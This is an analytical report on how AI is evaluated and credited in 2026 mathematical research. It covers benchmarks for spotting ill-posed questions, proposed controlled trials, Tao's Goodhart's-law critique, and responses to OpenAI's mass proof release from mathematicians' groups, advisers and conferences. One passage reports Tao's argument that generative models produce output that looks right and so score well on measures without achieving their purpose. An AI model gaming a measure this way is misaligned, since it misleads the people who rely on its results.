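*Soohak* tests whether models can recognise flawed questions. The organisers collected 99 questions that they had rejected from their main benchmark because the questions contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model earns credit only if it identifies the flaw. Each model also answered the 340 questions of the Challenge subset, which are at graduate level or close to research. The scores are averages over three attempts per question.

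| Model | Challenge questions solved | Ill-posed questions identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

None of the 11 models that the organisers tested identified more than half of the ill-posed questions. Spotting ill-posed questions seems to be partly separate from solving well-posed ones, since GLM-5 was the best model at spotting them but among the weaker models at solving. For comparison, five teams totalling 25 people, including olympiad medallists and PhD-level researchers, together solved 50.6% of a sample of 79 questions. All the models in the table are older than those that solved the major open problems of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

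Asking repeatedly helps to some extent. GLM-5 identified 73.7% of the ill-posed questions in at least one of its three attempts. Whether this is useful depends on how often a model also flags sound questions. Suppose one question in ten is ill-posed, and a model flags half of those but also 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, it will flag about five correctly and 4.5 by mistake. If the mathematician asks three times and takes any flag seriously, the model might catch 74% of the ill-posed questions but also flag 14% of the sound ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be mistaken.

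### Whether partnership is a passing stage

Testing AI as a partner may have little point if people soon have nothing to add. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, and so did GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs in First Proof. Lackenby filled a gap in a proof, but a stronger model might have filled it without him. Single models have also caught up with the co-mathematician. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4.

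One reply, from Litt, is that finding the right lemma can be harder than proving it. a16z's *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, which introduces a later conversation with him, calls the unit distance result impressive but says that models still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. Moradifam says that AI may suggest promising questions, but mathematicians decide which ones are worth understanding.

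Part of this reply is now weaker. A long proof needs many intermediate statements, and AI systems now choose these on a large scale, so they can evidently find useful lemmas when the goal is fixed. Choosing the goal is a different ability, which the main results of 2026 did not test because people had already asked the questions.

Nobody has a good way to measure how well AI chooses goals, so we can't conclude that it chooses them badly. Litt's earlier judgements about AI also went out of date quickly. In the Epoch AI interview, he said the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a middling or easy olympiad problem, but within months AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

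Partnership could still matter even if AI could do everything alone, because many mathematicians want to understand the results. Lackenby said the system works best when the user knows the area, and he saw little point in having it solve a problem he knew nothing about.

### What a fair test would need

None of the studies above compares mathematicians who use AI with similar mathematicians who don't. Zheng and colleagues reported selected cases, and Ding compared published texts. Litt complained that many people talked about accelerating science without trying to test this rigorously, and suspected they were misreporting how much the models helped them.

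A proper trial would include both specialists and people from neighbouring fields, since Lackenby's experience suggests that their results will differ. The developers shouldn't choose the participants. Bérczi said that using these systems takes skill and that the skill will make a big difference between mathematicians, so everyone would need some training first.

The tasks should come from real research. Lemmas with sealed proofs, like First Proof's, are easier to mark because the answer is known, but they test only proving. Some tasks should therefore be open-ended, such as spending a month finding and settling a worthwhile question about a new definition. Organisers should choose at random which tasks each mathematician does with AI, so that each person's work with AI can be compared with their own work without it. One weakness is that someone who already uses AI for two thirds of their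 working time may be slower without it than before they adopted it.

A third condition, in which the AI works alone with the same computing budget, would help answer the objection that partnership is a passing stage. If mathematicians with AI solve 60% of the tasks and the AI alone also solves 60%, the people add nothing to the success rate. If the AI alone and mathematicians alone each solve only 40%, the combination is better than either.

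The simplest outcome to measure is the number of correct results, judged by specialists who don't know who produced them, along with the hours each one took. But this would miss benefits like Rezchikov's, since he saved time on an idea that failed. The trial should also record how quickly people abandon bad approaches, and test whether they understand the results, for example by asking them to prove a variation without AI. Ding suggests checking later whether other researchers reuse the methods and take up the new questions.

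The trial would also have to be large. Suppose mathematicians solve 40% of tasks without AI and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 94 tasks in each condition (7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2²). If each task takes a week, the trial would take 188 weeks of mathematicians' time.

Small gains would be almost impossible to detect. If AI cuts the average time for a task by 2%, and the standard deviation of task times is half the average, the trial would need about 2 × 7.84 × (0.5 / 0.02)², or 9,800 tasks in each condition. Google's search engine may be a precedent. Older mathematicians Litt has asked generally think it made mathematics more productive, but he says the effect is hard to find in any measure.

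## What mathematicians want measured

Most benchmarks give credit only for solving a problem. In July 2026, Terence Tao asked whether that is what mathematicians want, in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main meeting. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research-level work, and asked what the work is for.

### Tao's argument

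Tao lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, training students and creating things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other people learned and taught to their students, and which eventually reached the textbooks. A hiring committee could therefore look at the problems a person had solved and assume that progress on the other goals would follow.

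This shortcut is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. For example, if a health ministry ranks hospitals by the length of their waiting lists, a hospital can shorten its list by making it harder to join, so a short list is no longer a good sign that a hospital is well run.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative models aim for output that looks right, so they are unusually good at doing well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to quote. The first reason is weaker when Lean checks the proof, because looking right is not enough, but the second applies equally to Lean proofs.

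He then starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds what it leaves out, one step at a time:

1. Somebody finds a proof. This is not enough, because mathematicians with public email addresses get a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures.
2. Somebody verifies the proof. Lean can do this, but the result may be a correct proof that nobody understands.
3. Somebody explains it clearly. Even a readable proof adds little if no one takes it up.
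4. Other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the standard theory. Textbooks state it in its natural generality, with the right proof rather than the first one.

Tao thinks the last step is the slowest and most valuable. AI depends on it too, because models learned mathematics from theories that people had already organized.

One result in OpenAI's October release passed the second step but not the third. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, would limit how well fast algorithms can do on many problems. One of these problems is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

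OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to piece together the properties of one part of the construction from claims all over the paper.

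Better writing would help, but Tao argues that a proof can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated Tao when he was young, but struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, backlogs will form at every later step. Tao therefore wants less credit for being the first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He also proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result, even if Lean has accepted the proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with proper credit to earlier work.

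### Which steps the tests measure

| Step | Existing tests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | PutnamBench, First Proof, FrontierMath Erdős and many others | People supply the questions |
| Verifying it | Open Proof Corpus, AutoformBench | Contest proofs and textbook theorems |
| Explaining it | First Proof's marks for exposition | Ten problems per round |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians | None | – |
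| Entry into the standard theory | None | – |

First Proof's refereeing comes closest to measuring acceptance, but it relies on two or three people who agreed to read each proof. Whether mathematicians in the field choose to use a proof is a harder test. The unit distance proof passed it within a week, when other mathematicians adapted its technique.

A benchmark could count this kind of reuse, but for most results it would have to wait years, and by then the model would be obsolete. The count would also be open to Goodhart's law, because AI can write the follow-up papers. Weinreich (2026) reports in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that tens of sequels to the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, and that AI sped up the writing of many of them.

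### The case for counting solved problems

Evaluators have good reason to concentrate on the first step, because a program can often check whether a model has solved an open problem, whereas a score for exposition depends on the referee's judgment.

Companies also have practical reasons to test unreleased models on mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model whose training began on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. Without such tests, OpenAI might have learned this only after releasing the model. It also says it needs these tests to build better tools for scientists.

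In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the aim should be to expand public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on proofs that nobody fully grasps, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any individual to absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together. The precedent is imperfect, because people wrote the classification and each author could explain their own part, whereas some AI proofs have no part that anyone can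 yet explain.

The companies' defenders can also say that the companies are following the profession's example. Zibrowius (2026) writes in *Disgusted by AI?* that mathematicians have always valued a first proof above a nicer proof or a beautiful explanation, and that the companies have only taken this culture to its extreme. Pachter (2026) agrees in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the companies don't aim at understanding, but says that mathematicians haven't nurtured students and ideas with much care either.

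In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his own best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia. He never wrote a proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would develop the theorem, but this culture gives credit for being first, so his claim removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

These criticisms are consistent with Tao's argument, since he also says that finding proofs was the only one of his five steps that mathematicians had ever made an explicit goal. They imply that mathematicians would have to change how they reward one another, whatever the companies do.

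### The case for human understanding

The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Tao quotes him, and many critics of AI companies start from the same idea.

A working group of 16 people turned it into recommendations in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and the total later passed 2,600.

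The working group fears that researchers will choose questions because AI can handle them, rather than because experts think they matter. It also objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks as evidence of a product's general reasoning ability. It wants credit and responsibility to stay with people, and peer review to remain the standard, with press releases and blog posts only supporting it. Mathematicians should also consider whether protecting these values is worth getting results later.

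In September, 25 Fields medallists criticised the use of open problems as benchmarks more directly. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that mass-producing answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. For example, supervisors often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills, and a problem is less useful for that once its solution is public.

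About 8,000 people had signed by late September. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, published a post explaining why he had not.

Weinreich goes further and argues that solutions matter less to mathematicians than the act of solving. Conferences invite people to speak about whatever they last proved, even if the result is minor. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because it was so hard that it inspired other research. On this view, a paper certifies that its author did the work and understood it, and a paper written by AI certifies nothing about the person who submits it.

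He compares that person to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only passed moves between the grandmasters.

Weinreich's argument explains why mathematicians might want to keep proving things themselves, as chess players still play chess. It is a weaker reason to ignore a correct answer that someone else needs.

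### The Association for Human Mathematics and Scott Aaronson

About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after he circulated his essay, and their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics. It launched on 9 September and had about 700 members by the end of the month.

The Association condemned OpenAI's October release a day later in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. It called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog.

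The Association's best argument is about consent. OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations of an independent group of mathematicians, but the group had begun by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI accepted some of the group's advice on how to publish but ignored the request to stop testing.

Aaronson rejects the Association's position in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove "all these bizarre new identities". Aaronson also stresses that the Association speaks only for its members.

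He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, but on a billion numbers its theoretical saving is on the order of a trillionth. He still thinks that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all the papers, they could do many new things with them, some practical.

Aaronson also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to "hold the AI companies' feet to the fire", both on their conduct in mathematics and on the much larger question of preventing a catastrophe. He agrees with the Association that the companies need outside pressure and that human understanding should stay central, but they disagree on whether to welcome the results in the meantime.

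### The advisory group

The group that OpenAI cited is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the group's eventual members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality terms.

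The group asked mathematicians for their views and got more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), cover what companies should do if they carry on testing private models. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. When nobody understands it yet, the company should:

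- cite earlier work that contains the ideas, even if the model found them independently
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper
- put the result in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof as far as possible
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
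- pay for the work of understanding the result

According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, AGMAI also wants fair access to powerful models, so that mathematicians aren't divided by whether they have it.

Under these rules, a company would report a success rate instead of a list of successes, and a proof that nobody understands would count as unfinished. OpenAI followed part of the advice in October. It reported how many problems it had tried and promised to fund workshops, but it put the results in its own GitHub repository. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

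### New rules for conferences and jobs

STOC, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

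An important theorem used to be enough for a strong submission, but now the author also has to show some understanding of it, which is close to Tao's rule about talks. A video is an easier test than a talk because nobody can interrupt with a question and the author can read out an AI-written explanation.

Despite the limit of five, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the 800 or so that each of the two previous editions received. FOCS, the other main conference, is surveying researchers on how it should change.

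*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) describes a similar proposal for hiring, made by a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Someone who used AI to write 30 papers would have no advantage in numbers over someone who wrote three. Older papers would still count as evidence of what a person can do, but a long list of new ones would be evidence of very little. Committees would have to spend more time on each candidate, and someone with four excellent new papers would have to leave one out.

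Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October. Their recommendations, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), would give less credit for the first proof of a result, especially if AI can find the argument with little effort. They recommend that departments reward good questions, exposition and work on shared libraries, and count turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution. They also recommend that a paper using a result cite whichever account helps the reader most, so a mathematician who explains a theorem well could collect more citations than the one who proved it first.

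Mathematicians don't agree on what to do when AI can reproduce a person's work. Before releasing a finished paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, Ronnie Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to the paper.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving no credit for work that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. If Danus counts as a standard tool, Cheng would get no credit for the proof, only for things like choosing the problem. The Harvard participants want departments to value the expertise a person gains by proving a result independently, even when AI work overlaps with the proof.

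Guo's rule measures what a person adds that a machine can't, so a paper would lose value whenever the tools improved. The Harvard approach measures what the person has learned. It seems fairer to a young mathematician, but only if the committee can establish that the person did the work.

### Is an unread proof a contribution?

An unread proof can be immediately useful. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once Lean had accepted Alpöge's proof, those theorems no longer needed the assumption, although nobody had read the proof's 17 million lines. Ramanujan's work is a precedent. He left thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, and mathematicians spent much of the following century proving them and finding new ideas along the way.

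Tao would call a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, because it has not yet helped the field understand anything. Both judgements can be right, since the proof establishes that a statement is true while the field still lacks the method. The practical question is who gets credit, and Tao has the better case there, because an unread proof is evidence of the system's ability rather than the submitter's.

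Explaining may not remain a human job either. Weinreich notes that Tao said his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported thoughts that AI had generated. If AI becomes good at exposition, giving more credit for it will not by itself protect mathematicians' work, and committees will have to test understanding in person.

### Who should choose the problems?

The Association and the medallists want the mathematical community to decide the direction of research. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it implies that mathematicians are spectators. Aaronson introduces the essay as being about how mathematicians can still decide which mathematics is interesting.

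But anyone has always been free to try a published problem. Erdős offered cash prizes for solutions and did not restrict who could win them. Once a company releases a strong model, other people will use it on the same problems, so a company that holds back from trying them only delays the solutions.

A problem can be solved for the first time only once, and an AI company can solve hundreds in a month. Students and specialists who had spent years on those problems bear most of the loss. FrontierMath Erdős is a partial answer because a mathematician chose its problems, which gave mathematicians a say in what the test covers but not in whether companies try the problems. Ending private testing, as AGMAI has requested, would give them that say, but the group has no way to enforce its request.

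### Who should pay for checking?

First Proof's referees in June cost $600 a day and needed a day and a half per proof. At that rate, one reading of all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts would cost about $650,000. The computing for the release may have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, so a company that can afford to produce the proofs could probably also afford a first reading.

Finding readers is harder, because only a few specialists can referee a given proof and they have their own research to do. Tao wants refereeing to earn more prestige. Weinreich thinks checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring, even if it earned prestige, and expects companies to offer to automate the checking too.

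Company money can also compromise the people who do the checking. Weinreich criticises First Proof because it accepted donations from companies whose models it tests, and some of the money went to research grants for the referees. AGMAI proposes that companies pay and existing non-profit institutions decide how to spend the money. Stopping work with OpenAI, as the Association calls for, would avoid the conflict of interest, but somebody else would then have to pay for the checking.
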